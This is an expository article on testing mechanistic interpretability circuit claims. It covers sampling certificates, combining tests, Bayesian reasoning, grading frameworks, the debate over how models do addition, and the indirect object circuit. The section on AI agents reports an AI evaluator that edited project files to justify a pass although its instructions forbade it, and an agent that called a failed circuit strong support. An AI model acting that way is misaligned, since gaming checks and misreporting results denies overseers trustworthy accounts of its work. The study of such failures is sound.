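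on either side of the average, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. To allow for constant checking, Asiaee replaces $\delta$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, which adds up to $\delta$ over all possible values of $n$. After 2,000 tests at 95% confidence, this widens the margin from 0.03 to 0.07. A more elaborate version, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, had a margin of only about 0.005 in one experiment.

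Pursuing failures needs a different correction, because a sample full of suspected failures makes the network look worse than it is. Asiaee draws some tests from the original distribution and some from the suspected failures, then weights each result in inverse proportion to how much the sampling favoured it. A swap sampled at twice its original rate counts half as much. The weighted average again estimates the score on the original distribution. This method helps find failures, but it can take longer to certify a good score, and in one case it needed 131 tests instead of 64.

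Asiaee applied the method to five circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Asiaee copied the heads' activations from a clean run into a corrupted one and measured how much of the logit difference returned. Each circuit restored 96–97% of it on average, and Asiaee needed fewer than 120 prompts to certify each at 90% or more.

These results measure recovery precisely but don't identify the mechanism. A 3-head circuit and a 13-head circuit pass equally easily, though they can't both be the complete set of components the model uses. The score also caps recovery at 100% on each prompt, which hides any overshoot. Asiaee states that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but doesn't show whether that quantity captures the causal structure of interest.

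The choice of interventions can matter far more than the sampling error. In another experiment, Asiaee compressed a layer of an image classifier from 512 units to 256 and swapped units between pairs of images. The best compressed network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several strengths of intervention, because the 99% figure holds only for mild ones.

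## Joining the evidence into one case

Every test described so far lets some wrong accounts through. A good case for a circuit therefore combines tests, chosen so that an account that slips past one is likely to fail another. The work goes in this order:

1. Split the claim into parts that could be false separately.
2. For each part, write down a test, the result that would refute the part, and the rival explanation that the test could exclude. Do this before running anything.
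3. List the assumptions that the tests share.
4. Run the tests and report every result, including failures.
5. State the scope that the results support, which may be narrower than the original claim.

A test is worth running when the circuit claim and a rival explanation predict different results. Even a perfect score is no reason to prefer the claim if the rival predicts the same score.

### An invented circuit

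Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", matching the verb to "keys" although "cabinet" is nearer. A researcher claims that five attention heads do this. Two *Marker Heads* act at each noun, attend to any preposition shortly before it, and mark the noun if there is one. Three *Reader Heads* attend from the last token to the unmarked noun and copy whether it is singular or plural. The heads and all the numbers below are invented. Percentages refer to the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb, except where the table gives a share of sentences.

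| Part of the claim | Test | Result that would refute it | Rival it could exclude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five heads are enough | Ablate all other heads, on sentences with new nouns | Under 80% recovered, or random circuits do as well | The list lacks a head that the task needs | 88% recovered; random circuits 5% |
| The model depends on them | Ablate the Reader Heads, then all five | Ablating all five costs no more than ablating random heads from the same layers | Other heads do the work | Readers: 18% lost; all five: 74%; random heads: 6% |
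| Marker Heads detect prepositions | Compute their attention scores for every word from the weights | Prepositions score no higher than other words | The heads look back a fixed distance, whatever the word | 41 of 45 prepositions in the top 1% of words |
| The marks determine which noun the Readers use | In "The keys to the cabinet", give each noun the mark it has in "Near the keys the cabinet" | The answer stays "are" | The Readers always use the first noun | Answer changes to "is" in 83% of sentences |
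| The model finds subjects only by these marks | Try "The keys that open the cabinet", where neither noun gets a mark | Errors are no more common than before | The model has another way to find the subject | **Refuted:** 3% errors on both kinds of sentence |

The last row belongs in the case alongside the four good results, because the failure also matters for the sentences with prepositions that the claim covers. The model uses something other than the marks to identify "keys" as the subject of "The keys that open the cabinet", and it may also use this in "The keys to the cabinet". The second row is another reason for caution. Ablating the Reader Heads alone causes a drop of only 18%, so other heads can probably compensate for them.

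The results support this version of the claim: "In sentences of the form 'The *noun* *preposition* the *noun*', with all MLP layers running, these five heads are enough to produce most of the preference for the right verb. The marks largely determine which noun the verb agrees with. Other heads can replace the Readers, and the model has some other way of finding subjects." This version is less exciting than the original, but it is specific enough for a critic to see exactly what to challenge.

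The tests also have weaknesses in common. The sufficiency, dependence and swap tests all mix activations from different runs, so an unnatural mixture could mislead all three. They use the same sentence pattern and the same pair of verbs, and none of them would reveal that the heads are no help in choosing between "was" and "were". Reading the weights involves no sentences at all, so it shares none of these problems, though the model might never use what the weights allow. (If the swap had needed a trained map, a comparison with randomised networks would belong in the table as well.)

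### Why methods should fail for different reasons

The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how much shared weaknesses matter. For a claim $H$ and a test result $E$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

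Suppose a circuit claim starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Three tests follow:

| Test | Correct claims that pass | Incorrect claims that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 90% | 18% | 5 |
| Reading the weights | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Swaps | 90% | 15% | 6 |

The ratios multiply if the tests are independent, meaning that an incorrect claim that passes one test is no more likely than other incorrect claims to pass the next. A claim that passes all three then has odds of $\tfrac14\times5\times4\times6=30$ to 1 of being correct, or a probability of about 97%.

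Suppose the researcher then runs a second faithfulness test that differs only in its replacement values. Most incorrect claims that passed the first test will pass the second for the same reason. If 75% of them do, compared with 90% of correct claims, the second test has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The odds are then $\tfrac14\times5\times1.2=1.5$ to 1, or a probability of 60%. Anyone who treated the second test as independent, with its own ratio of 5, would get odds of 6.25 to 1 and be far too confident in the claim.

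The same arithmetic applies to a failed test. Correct claims fail the faithfulness test 10% of the time and incorrect ones 82% of the time, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of about 0.12. One such failure, on a test independent of the other three, would lower odds of 30 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1, so hiding it would overstate the odds about eightfold.

For real circuits, nobody knows these rates well enough to calculate a verdict, and a test's ratio also depends on the rival explanation. A faithfulness test may be good at exposing a circuit with a missing head, yet have a ratio of exactly 1 against a redundant pathway. The calculation is more useful for deciding which test to run next. *Verdict Tier 4*, a page of the Mechanistic Validity framework, applies the same principle without numbers by withdrawing a claim's grade if two supposedly independent methods turn out to share an assumption.

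### Matching the wording to the evidence

Some disputes about circuits come from a sentence that claims more than the experiment could show. Joshi and colleagues sort claims with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three rungs, and evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one:

- *Association* concerns what goes with what. If a classifier can read from the Marker Heads' output whether a noun is the subject, the researcher may say that this information is decodable there, but not that the model uses it.
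- *Intervention* concerns what happens after a change. If ablating the heads spoils the choice of verb, the researcher may say that this ablation has this average effect on the sentences tested.
- *Counterfactuals* concern what would have happened in a particular case. "The model wrote 'are' here because of the marks" is a claim of this kind.

Circuit discovery gives evidence on the second rung, but a phrase such as "*the* circuit" suggests more. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They classified the claims largely by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use only out of habit. So the figure measures how ambiguous the wording is and doesn't mean half the findings are wrong.

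Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as mostly unverifiable for now, which may be too pessimistic for claims about one forward pass. A researcher can run the same sentence again with one activation changed, whereas nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. It is harder to decide what to hold fixed. If later heads compensate for an ablation, the effect of removing the head depends on whether that compensation is allowed. Joshi and colleagues require a counterfactual claim to specify what is held fixed.

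### Disclosing, accepting or grading

Three recent proposals would turn such advice into a standard. One would have authors disclose their assumptions, another would accept or reject each circuit, and the third would grade each claim.

Lin and Liu propose disclosure in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. A paper that makes a causal claim should:

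- say so in the abstract, and name the strategy that supports the claim;
- list its assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them;
- give, for each core assumption, a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it;
- discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. They take the idea from econometrics, where researchers normally state such assumptions. Doing so hasn't ended disputes in that field, but it gives critics specific claims to challenge.

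Lin and Liu's evidence that the field needs this is weaker than it sounds. Two people coded 30 papers and found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them, but they worked from abstracts and metadata, which would rarely show such a section. A separate audit of ten papers searched the main texts and also found no dedicated section, though six of the ten discussed assumptions in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and don't offer the counts as estimates for the whole field.

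*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) proposes accepting a circuit only if it is necessary, sufficient and *invariant*, meaning that its effects hold when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. For a circuit that controls grammatical gender in translations into French, changing "he" to "she" in the source changes the meaning, so copying the circuit's activations from one version to the other should change the French. Translating the source sentence into German keeps the meaning, so copying activations between the English and German versions should change the French very little. The circuit may use different heads for different languages, as long as the effects match.

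Long combines everything into one score,

$$T=\mathbb{E}_{I\sim P}\big[\text{Sim}(I)\big],$$

where $I$ is an intervention drawn from a planned mixture $P$, and $\text{Sim}(I)$ is 1 if its effect falls in the predicted range and 0 otherwise. The circuit passes if $T$ reaches a threshold $\eta$ overall and in each language or style.

Averaging weakens the rule, however. If a tenth of the interventions test necessity, a circuit that fails all of them and passes everything else still scores 0.9, so with $\eta=0.9$ the rule would accept a circuit that the model doesn't need. A separate threshold for each kind of test would fix this. Long describes experiments to compare the rule with existing methods but gives no results, so it isn't clear how many good circuits would pass.

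The Mechanistic Validity framework grades claims instead. Its page *Verdicts* defines five tiers, each of which requires everything in the tiers below it.

| Tier | Main evidence it adds |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim, a prediction that could fail, and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation does more damage than ablating a random set of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | Sufficiency, damage specific to the behaviour, and consistent results across prompts, ablation methods or seeds |
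| Triangulated | Agreement between methods with different assumptions, and tests on new kinds of prompt or another model size |
| Validated (within scope) | A known function for every component, a confirmed new quantitative prediction, and a tested boundary |

Two other verdicts are outside the ranking. A claim is *underdetermined* if rival accounts fit the evidence about equally well, and *disconfirmed* if a prediction fails or the result is an artefact. Every verdict also includes the strongest and weakest evidence, the gap that keeps the claim from the next tier, and the claim's scope.

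The proposals would treat the invented circuit differently. Disclosure would mean stating the assumption that no other pathway finds the subject, alongside the evidence against it. Long's rule would require the same tests in other phrasings or languages, and would then give a yes or a no. Under *Verdicts*, even the narrowed claim would be only causally suggestive, because nobody checked whether ablating the five heads also ruins unrelated tasks. The swap and the reading of the weights can't make up for that missing check. This seems harsh, but the verdict makes clear which experiment is missing, and here that experiment would be easy to run.

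Disclosure seems the best minimum for every paper, because it works with any method and needs no agreed pass mark. A grade is more useful to someone comparing many claims. A yes-or-no verdict suits a decision that depends on the circuit, such as whether to rely on it for monitoring a model.

### Cost, box-ticking and arbitrary thresholds

All three proposals require more work. Long concedes that running many interventions takes a lot of resources and suggests setting priorities. The likelihood ratios help with this, since a test that repeats an earlier one's weaknesses adds little for the effort. It makes sense to begin with quick tests that could refute the claim, such as a new set of template sentences, and to leave long series of swaps until the claim has passed them. Researchers can also reduce the work by claiming less. If they claim only that a circuit is sufficient, they need no evidence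 about the role of each head.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Lin and Liu anticipate boilerplate sections and propose telling reviewers to distinguish serious assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones, but reviewers may not have the time. Their protocol also lets authors satisfy the rule for an assumption by saying what evidence would count against it, without looking for that evidence. Writing down before the experiment what result would refute the claim is better protection, because it sets a threshold that the result can fail to meet. Researchers can still choose tests that the claim is bound to pass, so the table also needs a column for rival explanations.

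The 80% threshold in the invented table is arbitrary, as is the 85% that some papers use. *Verdicts* avoids a continuous score because a figure like 0.73 would suggest precision that the evidence lacks. But its tiers also have cut-offs, such as three testable predictions with two confirmed, and a claim that narrowly misses a cut-off stays in the tier below.

Long's answer is better because it gives the threshold a meaning. It sets the threshold so that only a small, stated share of *placebo circuits* would pass. These are random circuits or circuits chosen to predict something irrelevant. However, the threshold protects only against wrong claims that resemble the placebos. Random circuits do so badly at most tasks that a threshold can reject nearly all of them and still admit a circuit with the wrong algorithm. Harder placebos, such as a good circuit with one essential head removed, would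 help. Researchers should publish the raw scores in any case, so that readers can apply their own threshold.

### Two accounts of addition

Sometimes two teams each build a reasonable case and reach different conclusions. This happened with addition in language models, even though both teams studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama (version 3 in one study and 3.1 in the other).

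Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a set of separate rules that no overall algorithm organises. They found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four basic operations, and then examined its individual MLP neurons. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for correct answers. Many of these follow a simple rule. For example, one is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. On "226 − 68", it slightly raises the logits of 158 and nearby numbers, and neurons with other rules narrow the choice. The researchers matched 91% of the top neurons to a rule of this kind.

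Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued for a version of the clock algorithm from modular addition. They found that a model represents a number $a$ by $a$ itself together with

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\big)\ \text{ and }\ \sin\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\big)\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" finds that GPT-J represents numbers as a helix, which combines a line with circles of different periods $T$. The circle with $T=10$ tracks the last digit, and the one with $T=2$ tracks whether the number is odd or even. The paper tests whether GPT-J uses this structure by running it on a sum with one number changed, then patching in the helix's approximation of the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a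 polynomial with the same number of terms. The paper also finds a helix for $a+b$ later in the network.

The two claims agree on a good deal when compared part by part. In both, a few attention heads carry the numbers to the last token, and the MLP layers from the middle of the network onwards produce the answer. A neuron with a simple rule can also fit both claims. For example, one that is active whenever the answer ends in 3 follows both a heuristic and a wave with a period of 10.

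Neither side's main evidence rules out the other's account. A faithfulness of 0.96 is evidence about which components are enough, not about whether their rules combine into something more organised. The helix experiments show the format of the numbers better than they show how the MLP layers add them. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat the helix for $a+b$ as central to the clock algorithm, but any method that delivers the sum in that format would produce the same helix. In modular addition, for example, the pizza algorithm also ends with waves in $a+b$.

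How neurons combine would distinguish the accounts. If the trigonometric account is right, the outputs of neurons with the same period should add up to a vector that points to the angle of the answer. If the neurons implement an unorganised set of rules, there is no reason to expect this.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such groups in Llama 3.1 8B while studying questions such as "What month is six months after August?". The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month.

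Much of this computation happens in 28 neurons in one MLP layer, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting the rest of the layer to zero left accuracy at 86%. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs within a group add up to a vector at the angle for 22.

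The group with period 2 shows how the two accounts fit together. One of its neurons responds to an even number plus an odd one, and another responds to two even numbers. Each implements a heuristic of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe. Together they supply the parity of the answer, and without them the model gives more probability to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity.

So for small sums in this model, the rules and the trigonometry largely describe one mechanism at two levels of detail. Feucht and colleagues don't claim to have settled the wider dispute. They studied addition in one model, while Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations in several. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answer by changing the angles only after making the signal ten times stronger, which may take the model outside its normal range. They also suspect they missed neurons with long periods,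 because the 28 they found did worst when both numbers were large. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 might be part of a long-period wave, or it might be a separate rule.

A model can also contain both kinds of computation. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes this point about a related task, judging which of two measurements is larger, and adds that its methods can't rule out exact computation. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns that a label such as "addition circuit" suggests one self-contained mechanism, when researchers have found several that interact.

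In the terms of *Verdicts*, the helix as a format for numbers and neurons with simple rules are both well supported. Whether one algorithm organises those rules remains underdetermined outside Llama 3.1 8B. An obvious next experiment would look for the same groups of neurons in GPT-J and include subtraction.

### Circuit claims from AI agents

AI agents now run circuit experiments themselves, which adds a new rival explanation for a correct result. The agent may have learned the mechanism from the published paper during training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and had it work out what each component does. Its explanations came fairly close to the experts'. But when they asked the underlying model about the indirect object circuit without letting it run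 experiments, it listed the published groups of heads, with their layer and head numbers.

This was easy to miss because the model's analysis of the circuit never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terms, and still contained mistakes. Matching the published account is weak evidence that the agent can discover mechanisms, because a model that had simply memorised the paper would match it too.

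Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the agent's experimental results to estimate how much it relied on them. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than about 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so memory can't fully explain its performance. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the agent was able to interpret the results despite the noise or that it was remembering published findings. Unpublished circuits would make a better test because the agent couldn't have memorised them.

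The experts' answers aren't a perfect standard either. One head in Pythia-160M had been labelled a "previous-token head" in published work, but on ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that doesn't need expert answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their QK matrices, or their OV matrices, should barely change the model's output. On the indirect object circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups scored −0.28. This tests whether an agent has grouped the right heads together, but not whether the description of a group is correct.

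Rerunning the research catches other problems. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI evaluator that reruns a project's code, compares the results with the report and tests the findings on new data or models. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. In one project, an agent trying to replicate the indirect object circuit wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. The circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. In another, ablating the circuit claimed to be important did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components.

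The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had found, and 51 that the experts had missed. Its agreement with the experts was above 80% when it could run code and about 45% when it could not. The human reviews took 2.2 hours each on average, so automatic checks would also reduce the time needed to apply a demanding standard. These comparisons rest on one human reviewer per project, and all three reviewers helped write the study.

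Re-execution can't replace further tests of the mechanism. It shows whether a number follows from the code and data, but a badly designed ablation will produce the same misleading number every time. The evaluator's work also needs checking. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. It also missed 20 problems that people caught. In one project, an agent had reported a neuron's effect as an average over a set of tasks, but a human reviewer noticed that the figure came from the translation task alone.

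## Two published circuits judged on all three kinds of evidence

The indirect object circuit is a good one to judge because many papers discuss it, and other teams have had four years to test what the original study left open. They have had even longer to test induction heads, and the claim about those is much bolder. Wang and colleagues explained how one model handles one kind of sentence, while Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that one kind of attention head may account for most of what transformers of any size learn from their context.

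### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues found their heads by *path patching*, a form of activation patching that measures how one head affects one later part of the network. For each head, they did the following:

1. Run the model on an ordinary sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the activations.
2. Run the ordinary sentence again with this head's output taken from the three-name sentence. Hold every other head at its ordinary value, and record what the receiving part (the logits, say) now gets.
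3. Run the ordinary sentence once more, changing only what the receiving part gets, and measure the change in logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed stops the change from reaching the receiving part through them, so the result is the head's own effect.

With the logits as the receiving part, three heads raised the logit difference (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, written as layer.head) and two lowered it. The researchers then asked which heads influence the queries of those three, and repeated this step back to the start of the sentence. The table uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

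| Class | Heads | Acts at | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 3 | "to" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | "to" | Steer Name Movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | second "John" | Signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | The same, by another route |
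| Previous Token | 2 | "went" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | "to" | Take over if the Name Movers fail |

With all other heads ablated, these 26 heads keep 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, though that percentage varies greatly with the ablation method.

### Evidence for each role

The evidence is strongest for the Name Movers. They give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP layer and applied a head's OV matrix, then the matrix that produces the logits. The head's *copy score* is how often the same name came out among the top five tokens. It was above 95% for all three Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The Negative Heads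 scored 98% when the sign of the OV matrix was reversed, compared with 12% for an average head.

The evidence for the S-Inhibition Heads comes more from interventions than from weights. These heads attend mainly to the second "John", and patching all four together makes the Name Movers attend more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues then separated two signals in the heads' output, *which name* to avoid and *which position* to avoid. They replaced this output with output from sentences in which one or both signals differed. The table gives the resulting logit difference.

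| Name signal | Correct position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results roughly fit the formula

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,s_{\text{position}}+0.99\,s_{\text{name}},$$

where each $s$ is 1 for a correct signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. With both signals inverted, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Merely breaking the heads would be unlikely to produce such a clean reversal, so this is good evidence that they carry the information in question.

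The roles at the start of the circuit are less certain. Changing the position signal in the output of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads had at least 88% of the effect of changing it in the S-Inhibition Heads, so the signal seems to come from the earlier heads. But the team ran out of time to check the weights, including whether the QK matrices of the Duplicate Token Heads match identical tokens and whether their OV matrices copy positions.

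### Backup heads and completeness

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had compensated, and one of the Negative Heads had started to contribute to the right answer. The team added eight of the replacements to the circuit as Backup Name Movers, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave like ordinary Name Movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two mostly follow the subject's name. The label "Backup Name Mover" therefore describes the group's combined effect after ablation better than it describes each head's behaviour.

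A circuit without the backups could still be faithful, so the team needed a test that would notice their absence. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit. For a set of heads $K$ inside the circuit, the *incompleteness score* is

$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|,$$

the gap that remains after removing $K$ from both. A complete circuit should have a small score for every $K$. In the network with two redundant nodes, take {A} as the circuit and remove $A$. Nothing is left of the circuit, but the network still works because of $B$, so the score is large.

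Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the scores were small. Then they built subsets one step at a time, choosing heads that made a large difference, and found scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. One such subset combined two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. The team could not say what the high-scoring subsets had in common, and they acknowledge that the circuit fails this test.

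They also tested a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backups, the Negative Heads and a few others.

| | Published circuit | Naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from the model with nothing removed | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Gap after removing random sets or whole classes | Small | Often large |
| Largest gaps found by the step-by-step search | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

The naive circuit has the better faithfulness score. This may be because it omits both heads that help the right answer and heads that work against it, and the effects of these omissions cancel out. Removing just the Negative Heads from the published circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the model's. A researcher who chose between the two circuits on faithfulness alone would pick the one that leaves out more of the mechanism.

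The published circuit passes the team's own test of *minimality*, but the test is lenient. A head passes if, for some set $K$, ablating the head along with $K$ gives a different logit difference from ablating $K$ alone. Two of the backup heads matter only when all the Name Movers and Negative Heads have been removed, and even then they change the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41. The test also counts increases as well as decreases. With the other two Name Movers gone, ablating head 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. The circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests.

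The minimality results list a puzzling logit difference of 2.62 for the intact circuit, which would be 74% of the model's rather than 87%.

### When both names appear twice

In the original sentences, the repeated name is always the subject of the last clause, so the model could be ruling out either the repeated name or the subject. Wang and colleagues separated the two by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away. Both names then appear twice, but John is still the subject of the last clause.

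| Prompt | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about the subject | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about the recipient | 1.23 | 23.4% |

If the model simply dropped the subject of the last clause, the extra sentence about Mary should have done no harm. The jump in errors supports the claim that the model relies on repetition. An extra sentence about John did no harm, so the added length wasn't the cause. But the three-step algorithm can't account for the other 77% of cases, because it would drop both names, leaving nothing to output.

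The detailed account of the heads does a little better than the three-step summary. On these prompts, the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", so the Name Movers may receive competing signals. The researchers didn't follow this up, and they point out that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

### Larger models and another task

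A circuit found in one small model might be peculiar to that model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has 384 attention heads compared with 144 in GPT-2 small, and found all the same kinds of components. The clearest difference was in the negative head. Negative heads in GPT-2 small mostly lower the score of the right name, but the one in GPT-2 medium attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the score of the *wrong* name, which makes it the most important head for the task.

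They then gave the model a different task, in which a prompt lists, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. The model always answered with one of the three colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 heads that were most important for at least one of the two tasks, 25 were important for both. The heads that copy names also copied colours. The inhibition heads were active too, but they spread their signal over all the colours, so it did not help the model choose the right one.

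Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7% without causing any new mistakes. When they intervened on the inhibition heads alone, accuracy reached 81.5% and the copying heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the indirect object circuit predicts. The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so the model can't do this by itself. But the experiment is strong evidence that the connection between inhibition and copying works outside sentences about people. It also suggests that "Name Mover" is too narrow a label, at least in GPT-2 medium.

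In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the same algorithm in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. They found Name Movers, S-Inhibition Heads and copy suppression heads in all of them. For each link in the circuit, they divided the effect of ablating the proposed heads by the effect of ablating every head that could have supplied the signal. Most ratios were above 50%, and those for the heads that write directly to the output were above 70%.

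The algorithm was more stable than the list of heads. In the smallest of these models, head 4.6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the circuit kept working. The models also differed in details. The smallest had no Duplicate Token Heads, and copy suppression helped the right answer in Pythia, as the negative head does in GPT-2 medium. The Pythia models share a design and training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be.

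### Differences between prompts

An average over templates could combine several mechanisms. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying which signals from earlier components make each head attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups depending on which name comes first, and the rest of the wording hardly mattered. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead.

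The most striking difference in GPT-2 small concerned head 9.9, a Name Mover. The signals arriving at the last token, which determine what the head attends to, pointed in roughly opposite directions for the two name orders. Franco and colleagues interpret this as two distinct mechanisms. However, the original account also predicts a reversal, because Wang and colleagues inverted the position signal by swapping the order of the names. The head may therefore be running one procedure with a different value of one variable.

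Another of their findings is harder to fit into the original account. When the recipient is named second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". Head 9.9 then attends to the token carrying that signal. The model would therefore be finding Kelly directly as well as avoiding Jack. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate the recipient's position because they assumed it holds little task-specific information.

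The label is tentative because a language model wrote it after looking at examples. In a statistical check, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small matched their labels better than chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that circuits with different edges can run the same computation, but they didn't test for differences in the features inside a component, which is the kind of difference seen here. Deleting the "second item" signal and measuring how much worse the model gets at choosing the name would help settle the question.

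The choice of object can matter more than the order of the names. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* that GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", but on only 7.5% of prompts with other objects. They counted an answer as right only if the model wrote the recipient's name, so in some failures it may have written neither name. Such failures wouldn't contradict a claim about which of the two names the model prefers, but they would show how little that claim covers.

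### Which parts of the indirect object claim hold up

| Part of the claim | Standing | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers copy the name they attend to | Well supported by weights, attention and patching | Little doubt remains for names; tests on other words would show whether the label is too narrow |
| S-Inhibition Heads steer them away from the subject | Well supported, and similar in larger models | Working out how the position signal is encoded |
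| The earliest heads detect repetition | Partly supported | The checks of the weights that the team left out |
| The model relies on repetition alone | Doubtful | Comparing the circuit's errors with the model's when both names appear twice |
| The 26 heads are enough | True on average, with MLP layers running and averages as replacements | A match on individual prompts, under several ablation methods |
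| The list is complete | Not supported | Explaining the sets found by the step-by-step search |
| The heads are specific to this task | Unlikely | Ablating all 26 and testing other tasks |

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) begins to address the row on repetition by running the circuit on prompts that repeat the recipient's name.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the claim as "causally suggestive", close to "mechanistically supported". The grade seems fair, because under that framework a claim can't get a higher grade until someone shows that ablating the circuit leaves unrelated tasks intact. But some of the reasoning is unreliable, because the page treats the 87% that the circuit recovers as the drop from ablating it, and lists other models as untested despite the work on GPT-2 medium and Pythia.

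### What an induction head does

The indirect object circuit contains four Induction Heads, but researchers first described such heads in a simpler role, repeating a sequence. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. Two heads in different layers work together:

1. A previous-token head at "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came just before.
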